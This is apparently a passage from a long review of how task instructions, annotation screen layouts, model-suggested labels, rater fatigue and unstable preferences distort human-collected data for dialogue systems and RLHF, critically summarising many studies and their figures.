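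Some of the contrast comes from how the scenarios were written. A story about Brittany and a dachshund contains many words that nobody needs when booking a table, which lowers the share of its words that users repeat. How often users repeat the exact wording of requirements is a better measure of priming, although it too was bound to fall once the scenarios no longer stated the requirements directly. The languages also differ, and there are only ten scenarios. Budzianowski and colleagues had claimed that their method made the data more diverse, and MultiWOZ does have a larger vocabulary than the earlier datasets they list. A larger vocabulary is compatible with heavy copying, because vocabulary tends to grow with the amount of text, and MultiWOZ has nearly six times as much text as the largest of those datasets.

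CROWDSS shows that vague scenarios greatly reduce copying. Frommherz and Zarcone did not train a dialogue system on their dialogues or compare them with real requests to a voice assistant, so the benefit to users remains a reasonable guess. Some cues also remained. Participants saw a map of an imaginary town, and one asked for a restaurant in "Nordstadt", a label that appeared on the map but not in the scenario.

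### Examples that people copy

Instructions often include a few examples to show workers what to write. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for repeated wording in the examples given to workers for 14 datasets, mostly of questions and answers. On average, 73% of the examples for a dataset shared one dominant pattern, and about 61% of what the workers wrote followed it.

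One of the datasets, ClariQ, contains questions that a dialogue system might ask to clarify a vague request. Of the 18 examples in its instructions, 72% used "are you", "would you" or "do you". The share rose to 85% in the training data and 89% in the test data. Providing many examples therefore doesn't add much variety to the collected questions if the examples are worded alike.

Some patterns, such as using "how long" to ask about duration, would have been common anyway. To see how much the examples added, Parmar and colleagues gave graduate students the instructions for two of the datasets, with and without examples, and collected responses from ten people. "How long" appeared in 68% of questions about the duration of events when the instructions had examples and 38% when they did not. For questions about who or what a passage refers to, the dominant pattern, "What is the name", appeared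 in 32% with examples and 8% without. The experiment was very small, but it helps to separate the influence of the examples from ordinary usage.

The team then trained language models on seven of the datasets and compared their F1 scores on test questions with and without the pattern. The smaller models averaged 56.4 on questions with the pattern and 52.4 on the rest. The gap was 1.4 points for larger models, which the team tested on six of the datasets. When the smaller models were trained only on questions with the pattern, their average on other questions fell to 42.2.

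Parmar and colleagues conclude that instruction examples lead researchers to overestimate how good their models are. This is often true, but the difference between a model's scores on questions with and without the examples' pattern does not directly measure the overestimate. Questions without the pattern may be harder, and in one dataset the model trained on all the data did better on them. The effect on the overall score also depends on how real users phrase things. In ClariQ, the smaller model scored 30.5 on questions with the pattern and 26.9 on the others. Since 89% of the test questions have the pattern, its overall score is about 30.1. If only half had the pattern, the score would be 28.7. That difference of 1.4 points is modest for a single model, but it could change the ranking of two models with similar scores.

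The larger models in the study were generally less sensitive to the pattern, and today's chatbots are far larger than any of them, so they probably cope better with unfamiliar phrasing. But a test that consists mostly of "Would you like" questions would still be a poor measure of how they handle anything else.

### Instructions for people who write for chatbots

People who write prompts and example answers for general chatbots also work from written guides. InstructGPT's developers suspected that their guide had made the model hedge too much. Researchers do not yet seem to have tested this kind of effect with a randomised comparison of guides. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about prompts, and much of it is indirect.

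Instructions can determine what people talk about. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), people from many countries talked to chatbots under three kinds of instruction, which steered them towards their values, steered them towards a controversial subject or left the subject open. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) analysed 7,463 of these conversations and counted 2,308 about values, 2,279 about controversy and 2,876 without guidance, so the instructions had steered the subject in 61% of them. Anyone who treated the whole collection as everyday chatbot use would overestimate how often people want to argue about politics. But PRISM records which instruction applied to each conversation, so researchers can analyse the unguided ones separately.

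Instructions appear to have a smaller effect on how polite people are. In *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025), participants used chatbots to search for data, once with a guided task and once freely. They hardly ever greeted the chatbot, thanked it or apologised to it in the free task, and did so slightly more often in the guided one. The chatbot had an assigned role in the guided task and opened about 20% of its replies with a greeting or similar phrase, so participants may have been responding to these phrases as much as to the instructions.

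A larger study concerns red-teaming, in which people or programs write prompts meant to make a chatbot misbehave so that developers can fix the weakness. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 such exercises and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words. They then ran a simulation in which only the instructions varied. The wording affected how many weaknesses were found. Instructions with examples were associated with more successful attempts, and instructions that defined the harm in question were associated with fewer. The prompt writers in the simulation were language models, so people may respond differently, but the results still depended on whoever wrote the instructions even with models writing the prompts.

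Some researchers have begun to rewrite task sheets for human participants. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) started from customer service tasks designed for simulated users, one of which included the line "you are a mysterious person". Showing people the full sheets would have dictated their emotions, given them every detail at once and revealed the intended solution. The researchers had a language model reduce each sheet to the customer's goals and necessary facts, and let participants decide how to behave.

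Researchers often use human participants as the standard for judging simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared people with simulated customers on 165 airline and shopping tasks. In its example, the human participant received role-playing rules and an instruction to book a flight from New York to Seattle. Such a person is probably a better stand-in for a customer than a language model is, but has no trip to take and no money at stake.

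### Remedies and what they cost

Using several guidelines is the simplest remedy. Byrne and colleagues changed their instructions from time to time, for example by asking users to change their mind after ordering or telling operators to say that an item was unavailable. This takes little work beyond the writing, but somebody must record which version each conversation came from. Without that record, Hansen and Søgaard could not have compared the two orders. Using several guidelines also only adds the variations that the writers think of. If no version of a task sheet mentions bus numbers, participants may not mention them either.

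Another option is to let people choose their own goals. Users in Taskmaster-1 picked a film that was actually showing, and workers who wrote both sides of a conversation could decide the order of the details. Those written conversations contain 8,218 different names of people, places and things, compared with 1,338 in MultiWOZ, even though MultiWOZ has more conversations. However, operators must handle requests that no database covers. Byrne and colleagues gave theirs two hours of training and met with them weekly. Having one person write both sides is much cheaper, but the writer never misunderstands the other speaker, so the data lack an important part of real conversation.

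Indirect scenarios take longer to write than templates, and users may miss a hint. Frommherz and Zarcone reduced the work by using each of their ten scenarios for several dialogues. Different workers who continued the same opening shared only 32% of their vocabulary in the next turn, so reusing a scenario did not make the conversations identical. They still had to check and prepare the data between turns. They suggest building templates from whole vague sentences, which would make the method cheaper. A language model could now draft these templates, but a person should check them for phrases the model repeats.

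Leaving examples out of the instructions reduces copying but makes an unfamiliar task harder to understand, so varied examples are usually a better compromise. Parmar and colleagues recommend keeping a growing pool of diverse contributions and showing each worker a different random selection. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) cites some earlier support for this, a 2017 study in which examples taken from previous contributions led workers to write more varied paraphrases. The pool needs regular checks, because a phrase that becomes common early will appear in more and more people's examples.

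None of these remedies shows whether the finished system will work for people who have read no instructions. To find that out, developers need test data gathered in another way. For *The Lab vs The Crowd*, Lopes, Chiyah Garcia and Hastie (2020) collected conversations about the same emergency on an offshore energy platform from crowdworkers typing to each other and from people speaking to a robot or smart speaker in a laboratory. A model trained on the crowdworkers' conversations chose the right next move 65.0% of the time on similar conversations, but only 31.7% of the time on the laboratory ones. The two collections differed in nearly everything except the task, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of instructions. It does show that a system can score much higher when its test data was collected in the same way as its training data.

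Laboratory sessions are slow and expensive, and the best test data would come from real users. Companies seldom release their logs because of privacy and competition. One public exception is WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to use the conversations. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) found that WildChat users wrote and revised requests for stories in ways that differed significantly from standard benchmarks. It also warns that these users were probably more technically minded than most people, or keener to stay anonymous. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) addresses some of this skew by training models on prompts from one group of WildChat users, such as early and infrequent users, and testing them on prompts from late and frequent users.

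A developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on test data first. De Vries and colleagues give the same advice, because testing needs far fewer conversations than training. The 211 Reddit sentences, from only about 100 comments, were enough to reveal a 13-point drop that did not appear in more than a thousand sentences from the original collection.

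## How the labelling screen and the labeller's condition change the labels

People who label a company's collected conversations may mark what each caller wants, whether a message is abusive or which of two replies is better. Their labels depend partly on the screen they use. Suppose a user types "Wow, you're useless" to a booking assistant, and the developer wants to know whether the message is a complaint and whether it is abusive. An annotator who answers a separate yes-or-no question for each has to make both decisions. If the screen shows both options in a list instead, an annotator may tick "complaint", think that is enough and move on. The message could then be labelled abusive in one dataset but not in the other, even though both annotators understood it.

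Survey researchers have studied such effects for decades. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) note that people tend to settle for an acceptable answer instead of weighing every option, and that changes in wording and order affect answers to opinion questions more than answers to factual ones.

### The same tweets on five screens

Kern and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens when people label training data. They recruited 917 crowdworkers in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech, which attacks or insults a group, and for offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and up to 50 tweets. Each tweet got labels from three people in each layout.

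| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: both labels and "neither" on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

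Annotators using layout D found a quarter more hate speech than those using layout A in the same tweets. Layout A gave the lowest figures for both labels. Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common layout in practice because it takes the fewest clicks.

The labels for individual tweets also differed between layouts. The researchers took the majority label for each tweet in each layout and compared the layouts using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between pairs of layouts ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Some of the disagreement would have arisen even without a change of layout, because another three people using the same screen would also have labelled some tweets differently. The experiment couldn't measure how much, because it had no second group of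 labellers for each layout.

To see whether the differences carried over into trained models, the team trained BERT separately on each layout's labels for 2,250 of the tweets. They repeated the training ten times per layout and tested the models on the other 750 tweets, using labels from all five layouts. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets that have the label and its accuracy on tweets that don't. It ranged from 77.2% (layout A's training labels) to 80.2% (layout C's) for offensive language, and from 68.1% (layout C's) to 70.4% (layout B's) for hate speech. Changing the screen layout could therefore raise or lower balanced accuracy by two or three percentage points.

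Accuracy here means agreement with the crowdworkers, who may be wrong. Models trained on layout A did badly on offensive language. Four-fifths of the test labels came from other layouts, but this mismatch is probably not the main reason, because models did no better when their training and test labels came from the same layout. Layout A's test labels were harder than average to predict for offensive language but the easiest for hate speech. The experiment shows that layout matters, but it doesn't establish which layout is best.

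Layout A's low figures have several possible explanations. Hate speech came first in the list, and some annotators may have ticked it and stopped. Seeing both labels together may have made annotators think too hard about the difference between them. The instructions may also have contributed, because they defined offensive language as falling short of hate speech but said a tweet could contain both. An annotator who took the definition literally would never have ticked both boxes.

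Kern and colleagues regretted not testing layout A with the labels reversed, but a later experiment suggests that reversing them might not have changed much. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people ten versions of the instructions for rating offensiveness and for naming emotions. Replacing the set of labels changed people's answers noticeably, while reversing their order affected people less than it affected language models.

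### Order and fatigue

The order of the questions can also affect the labels, but the size of the effect varies. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from 2022 in which annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The share labelled offensive hardly changed. Layouts B and C repeat the comparison, with a gap for hate speech of only 1.4 percentage points. Kern and colleagues report that this gap was statistically significant, but a simple calculation from the totals puts it at only about twice its standard error.

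Earlier items can also influence a label. After ten vicious messages, "Wow, you're useless" may look mild, which survey researchers call a contrast effect. The opposite, assimilation, occurs when one abusive message makes the next seem abusive too. An annotator quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported a contrast effect, tending to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. That is one person's impression, but *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) cites a 2024 study which found that the order of items affects labels.

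Fatigue is harder to isolate. In layouts D and E, annotators went through their tweets twice, once for each label. They applied a label less often when it came second than other annotators did when it came first, by 1.7 points for hate speech and 4.6 for offensive language. Kern and colleagues suspect boredom and fatigue, but say they did not test for either. Annotators had also already seen every tweet by the second pass, which may have made the language less shocking.

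*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), a study of a longer project, has the same difficulty. It followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign that two of the three students had begun to label on autopilot.

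The runs are weak evidence of this. If the tweets were in random order, even a perfectly attentive annotator would produce an average run of about 1.6, given the dataset's overall mix of labels. The fall in agreement is more striking, but it has several possible causes. The sharpest drop came in a batch that coincided with coursework deadlines. The students also labelled the early batches at nearly the same time, but in the last batch their labels for the same tweet were more than 20 days apart on average.

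Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases alike. That may be right, but although the software hid the students' labels from one another, they may also have been sitting together and talking when they worked at the same time.

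### Suggested labels as anchors

Many developers now have a language model propose labels and ask people to check them. The proposed label can become an anchor, so the check may be less of a safeguard than it seems. An annotator who sees "complaint" before reading the message may look for signs of a complaint and accept the label if it is plausible, even if another label would have come to mind first without the suggestion.

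In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much seeing GPT-4's suggested labels changed the labels people chose. They hired 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from recorded group conversations, including 200 from New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt, and those labelling the New York excerpts could choose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text, as text disclosing that they came from an AI, or as highlighted options. A label counted as the crowd's choice if at least three of the five annotators chose it.

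The crowd chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when the screen did not suggest them and 81% to 87% when it did, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The share of GPT-4's labels with unanimous support rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. The suggestions also changed how New Yorkers appeared in the data. The label "basing decisions on data" applied to four excerpts in the control group and 19 in a group that saw suggestions as text.

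The annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds on each New York excerpt, compared with 54 seconds without help. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about the quality of the suggestions. Annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. Their failure rate on check questions stayed about the same, but these questions used excerpts on which nearly everyone had agreed, so they would not have caught subtler mistakes.

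Some of the shift towards GPT-4's suggestions may have improved the labels. Someone considering 20 labels can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of it. Schroeder and colleagues had no agreed right answers for telling useful reminders from errors, and labels this subjective may not have any.

Labels made with a model's suggestions are a poor test of that model, even if every suggestion was reasonable. Suppose a model proposes ten labels and unassisted annotators choose four of them. If annotators who see the proposals choose eight, the model's apparent success doubles although its answers haven't changed. Schroeder and colleagues found this pattern with GPT-4, whose F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.47 against unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when scored against labels made with its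 own suggestions. A company that tests a chatbot's intent classifier this way could release it after greatly overestimating how well it identifies what callers want.

Checking can also fail when there is a clear right answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the task's rules. Everyone saw suggested figures, so the experiment can't show how many errors people missed because of anchoring and how many because the rules were difficult.

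Participants who had to type the correct figure after rejecting a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions, as one might expect when disagreeing takes more work. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other participants. People who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make participants noticeably more careful afterwards.

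### The hypothesis of a shared rater state

The people who compare chatbot answers for RLHF may work long shifts and read distressing material. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained strain could change which answers they prefer. A rater who has spent hours reading about abuse and self-harm might start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort over answers that move on to practical advice. This change within one person would be separate from lasting differences in values between raters, and from the possibility that some raters have no settled preference until asked.

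More data would not remove such a shift, or any other bias that many raters share. In the paper's example, raters make 20% of their comparisons under strain, and strain raises the chance that they choose the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The comforting answer's overall win rate then rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. The effects would cancel out if strain pushed some raters towards comforting answers and others equally far away from them.

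Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting prompts may also make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within each group. These raters would provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters, since 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48. The correlation makes the estimate less precise, but the three-point shift would remain even if the raters worked independently.

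Measuring agreement between raters would not reveal the problem, and agreement could rise. If 70% of raters prefer the comforting answer, two random raters agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If strain raises that share to 73%, they agree about 61% of the time, and a manager who checks only agreement would think quality had improved. A shift against the majority would lower agreement slightly, but so would a batch of harder prompts. Testing the reward model on more comparisons from the same workforce would not help either, because those comparisons would contain the same shift.

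The paper offers a hypothesis and an audit plan but reports no measured effect. Its figures are illustrations, and its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review violent and abusive posts. The planned audit would give chatbots 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measure features such as how soon each answer validates the user's feelings. A pilot on three versions of an open model would check whether these measures work. Even a clear pattern would not show that the raters' condition caused it, since a company may have wanted a warm chatbot.

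A more direct test would give the same comparisons to raters at randomly chosen points in their shifts. If preferences moved steadily in one direction over the shift, the raters' condition would be a much more likely explanation. Companies could run this test with ordinary prompts, without deliberately distressing anyone.

### From tweets to dialogue

Most of this evidence comes from short, separate pieces of text. Kern and colleagues and Abdulmumin and colleagues used tweets, and Beck and colleagues used tables. Schroeder and colleagues used excerpts from real conversations, averaging 592 characters. These are the closest to dialogue-system data, but the conversations were between people.

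The same effects probably occur when people label dialogue, because they can skip an option or accept a plausible suggestion just as they can with tweets. The size of the effects may be quite different, though. The layout could matter about as much for judging whether a chatbot's reply is rude, since that is a matter of opinion, much like offensive language. It could matter less for judging whether a caller mentioned a date, which leaves less room for interpretation.

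Unlike separate tweets, the turns of a conversation have to be read in order, so an annotator's label for one turn becomes part of the context for the next. Someone who marks a caller as angry in the second turn may later read "Fine, 8 o'clock then" as sarcasm. Conversations are also longer and take more effort to label, which could tire annotators sooner and make a ready-made label more tempting.

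### Remedies

Kern and colleagues recommend using several layouts instead of one. A mix of their five would have put hate speech at about 30%, a compromise between the layouts that may not be right. They compared the layouts with one another but did not train a model on a mixture, so they did not test whether mixing improves the finished model. Varying the layout of the test data is still useful because it shows whether a model's score depends on a particular layout.

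Randomising the order of items for each annotator takes little effort, and Eckman and colleagues recommend it. Like shuffling the display order of two answers, it turns a consistent influence into random error. With only three labels per item, much of that error will remain. For dialogue, developers can shuffle whole conversations but have to keep the turns within each one in order.

The most direct protection against anchoring is to have people record their own label before they see a suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues did not test this sequence, but their comparison of labels made with and without suggestions supports keeping the first judgement independent. Labelling first takes more time than checking suggestions, so a developer may want to reserve it for test data, where anchored labels most inflate the model's score.

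Beck and colleagues tested two other remedies. Removing the need to type a correction made people reject more suggestions, including correct ones, and did not improve accuracy. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, although a larger or more attainable bonus might have an effect.

Breaks are a sensible precaution, but there is less evidence for them. *BanglaMemeX* (2026), which built a collection of 3,000 labelled memes, required annotators to take a break of 10 to 15 minutes after every 45 to 50 minutes of work. It also limited them to about 40 to 50 memes a day, because they had reported losing concentration beyond that point. It had no comparison group working without breaks. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) tried assigning work according to annotators' mood and fatigue, but the annotators were simulated.

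Developers should also record when each person labelled each item, and in what order. Without such records, Abdulmumin and colleagues would have known only that overall agreement was 0.76, "excellent" by conventional standards, and not when it fell. The records are less useful for catching people who work too fast. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high, and had stopped getting much faster by the time it fell sharply.

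## Preferences formed while answering

A suggested label or a different screen layout can change a rater's answer, but raters may not have had an answer before they were asked. Suppose a developer shows someone a booking assistant's greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and asks for a score out of 100. Most people have never thought about how good a greeting is, so they make up a number to get to the next screen, and they may make up a different one a week later.

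Survey researchers have known about this problem since at least the 1960s. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people answered the same political questions at different times. Their answers on several issues correlated only weakly. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF often treats such answers as human values.

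### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four kinds and propose ways to tell them apart.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference about the item. Researchers can test for non-attitudes by having the same person score the same item again once they have forgotten their first score. If the first score was a non-attitude, the second will tend to be unrelated to it.

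A constructed preference is one a rater puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A chatbot's neutral reply to "Do you think Kanye is a good role model?" may seem balanced to a rater one day and evasive the next. Researchers can test for constructed preferences by changing the wording but not the meaning, since new wording can bring different considerations to mind. Constructed preferences still carry some information. Someone who picks answer A in 75% of settings has a weak preference for A, and the paper accepts that training a model on it can be reasonable.

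A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, for example when a rater misunderstands the scale or skims the text. One person gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that just repeated the user's message. Reordering the answers helps catch raters who pick whichever comes first to save effort.

A genuine preference should survive repetition, rewording and reordering, and should fit the rater's answers to related questions.

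The tests overlap, since a person with no opinion about greetings may fail all of them. None of them detects a rater who consistently misreads the question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) may contain an example. Its raters scored the similarity of two chatbot answers from 1 to 5, and when they saw a pair again in reverse order, no score moved by more than one point. This test is lenient, because one point is a quarter of the scale. Still, the raters were steadier than their low agreement with one another would suggest (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 for similarity of meaning). They may have had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning. To find out, a developer would have to ask them how they understood the question, or check whether particular items divide groups of raters in unexpected ways.

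### Repeated ratings in PRISM

PRISM, the collection of chatbot conversations with people from many countries, includes participants' scores for the replies. Ghafouri and colleagues report 683 pairs in which one person scored replies to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the greeting quoted earlier on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

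The 20% does not measure how often raters contradicted themselves, because raters can reasonably give different scores to different replies. The prompts matched in all 136 pairs, but only 65 pairs had identical replies, and only 44 of those 65 also came from the same model.

An appendix counts far more pairs at the same similarity threshold (43,933), of which 54.9% differ by at least 15 points. The rate is nearly the same for loosely similar prompts (54.0%) and identical ones (54.8%). If it measured self-contradiction, it should fall as the prompts became more alike, so it probably reflects differences between the replies. The paper also states that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure fits the larger count better than the smaller one and probably has the same weakness.

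The 44 exact repeats are better evidence. The researchers classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They chose these cases because the scores differed, and they acknowledge that this prevents them from estimating how common each kind is overall. Non-attitudes would make up about 6% of all repeats if raters scored another 400 consistently, but about 30% if they scored only another 40 consistently.

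The categories also depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. All 44 cases failed the repetition test, so the researchers sorted them largely by the content of the exchange. They classed all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no plausible preference about them. The match between content and category therefore follows largely from the method, though the paper treats it as support for its scheme. Raters may also have had the rest of the conversation in mind. Someone who scored "You're welcome!" 100 on one occasion and 50 on another may have received better advice the first time.

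### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

In PluriHarms, a dataset about harm, 100 people rated prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared the same person's ratings of prompts they judged to be the same request in different words. They found three such pairs of prompts. Of the 281 pairs of ratings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm ratings | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
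|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5 of 100 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 20 of 90 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 22 of 91 |

For the app, individual raters changed their scores a great deal, but in both directions, so the averages were almost equal. More raters would correct this kind of inconsistency, but not the 15-point shift in the average for the reactor. The Goldman Sachs requests produced few large differences, partly because nearly everyone rated them close to zero.

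One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some of the decisions are debatable. The researcher treated the two versions of the app request as equivalent, although only one includes a reassurance that the weaknesses will not be exploited. In a pair about self-injury, the researcher counted a similar reassurance as a real difference in harm. In the reactor pair, one version mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, which may sound like ordinary engineering to a layperson. A rater who scored the second version lower may have misunderstood it.

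### Strict raters and consistent raters

In the paper's most striking result, filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random selections of the same person's ratings and counted a low ratio as consistent.

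But requests within a theme can differ in seriousness, and a careful rater should score them differently. For example, a strict rater might score five requests about self-harm, ordered from fairly mild to very serious, at 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, while a more lenient rater gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Both orderings are sensible, but the variance is 16 for the strict rater and 800 for the lenient one, whose scores had more room to vary.

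Dividing by each person's usual variation may not solve this. If half of all prompts resembled these five and the other half were harmless and scored 0, the ratio would be about 0.01 for the strict rater and 0.6 for the other, so the strict rater would look far more consistent.

This could explain much of the paper's finding that the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. That may be true, but strictness could also make raters appear more consistent.

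In the simulation, panels of five raters judged each prompt, which counted as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters reversed the verdict for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half reversed it for 11. These counts need to be compared with the effect of removing a random half of the raters, which would also change some verdicts, but the paper does not report how many. The results do show that verdicts from small panels depend on who is on them. The paper acknowledges that whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model is an open question.

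### Inattention and averaging

Inattention is a simpler explanation for raters' inconsistency. It probably explains some of it, since people can pass an attention check and still lose interest by the tenth greeting, but there are good reasons to doubt that it explains everything. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently. It also varies with wording and content, which carelessness alone would not explain. Background, politics and psychological traits predicted little of it, so developers cannot easily screen out inconsistent raters when hiring.

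Another objection is that inconsistencies average out over thousands of ratings. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, gives some support for this. It repeatedly split the ratings into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates matched closely, with a reliability of at least 0.966 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so an unreliable rater can still contribute to a stable average.

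Ghafouri and colleagues reply that averaging may not remove systematic inconsistency. Comparing the split halves could not reveal this kind of inconsistency, because both halves came from the same screen and question. The app and reactor requests illustrate random and systematic inconsistency, but there are too few pairs to tell which is more common.

### Making the same comparison twice

PRISM and PluriHarms use scores out of 100, while RLHF usually uses choices between two answers. Choices may well be more stable, because a rater does not need to remember what a 70 means. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with answers that drew on a chatbot's memory of the user. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly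 better".

The percentages come from small samples (34 of 46 comparisons and 17 of 29), so the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The 32% who did not repeat their choice include people who switched to "about the same", which is a smaller change than a reversal. Even so, about a third of these preferences did not last three days. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons, which is sensible if the aim is a clear signal but leaves out the close comparisons.

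Raters who see little difference between two answers need a way to say so. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. Of their disagreements, 63% were between a tie and a clear choice, and when two raters both picked a winner, they agreed well. Without the option of a tie, some raters who saw no difference would have had to pick a winner anyway, and their choices would have looked like real preferences in the data.

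Checking consistency is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. Repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each costs $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify very inconsistent raters but not to rank the rest. If someone's true consistency is 70%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

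### Secretly swapped choices

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another option. In the original 2005 experiment, researchers showed people photos of two faces, asked which they preferred, and then secretly handed them the other photo. People detected only 13% of the swaps, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when a chatbot answer they rejected is presented as their choice. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked for a written justification. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps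 (91%), and 39 of the 50 reported none.

The justifications give a more mixed picture. With the help of language models, Wu classified each one by the answer it seemed to describe.

| What the justification described | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| The answer the participant had originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| The answer shown after the swap | 42 (21%) |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 (35.5%) |
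| The swap itself | 18 (9%) |

One participant chose an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

People can defend an answer they rejected moments earlier, so a written justification is weak evidence that a label is sound. A manager who reads only the explanations might approve both the original choice and its opposite.

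This result doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. Participants had read two short, unfamiliar texts and then saw only one of them, with no indication of its earlier position. They may have had a good reason for their choice and forgotten which text it applied to. In about a third of the swaps, they still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Some may also have noticed a swap and said nothing, since nine people who reported no swaps during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

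The swap also doesn't resemble ordinary RLHF, where the company records the rater's first click and nobody changes it afterwards. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but don't object would produce the same corrupted training signal, but this is only a problem if something corrupts the label after the choice. The rest of the paper, on language models as judges and on reward models trained with corrupted labels, does not test whether the human choices were stable.

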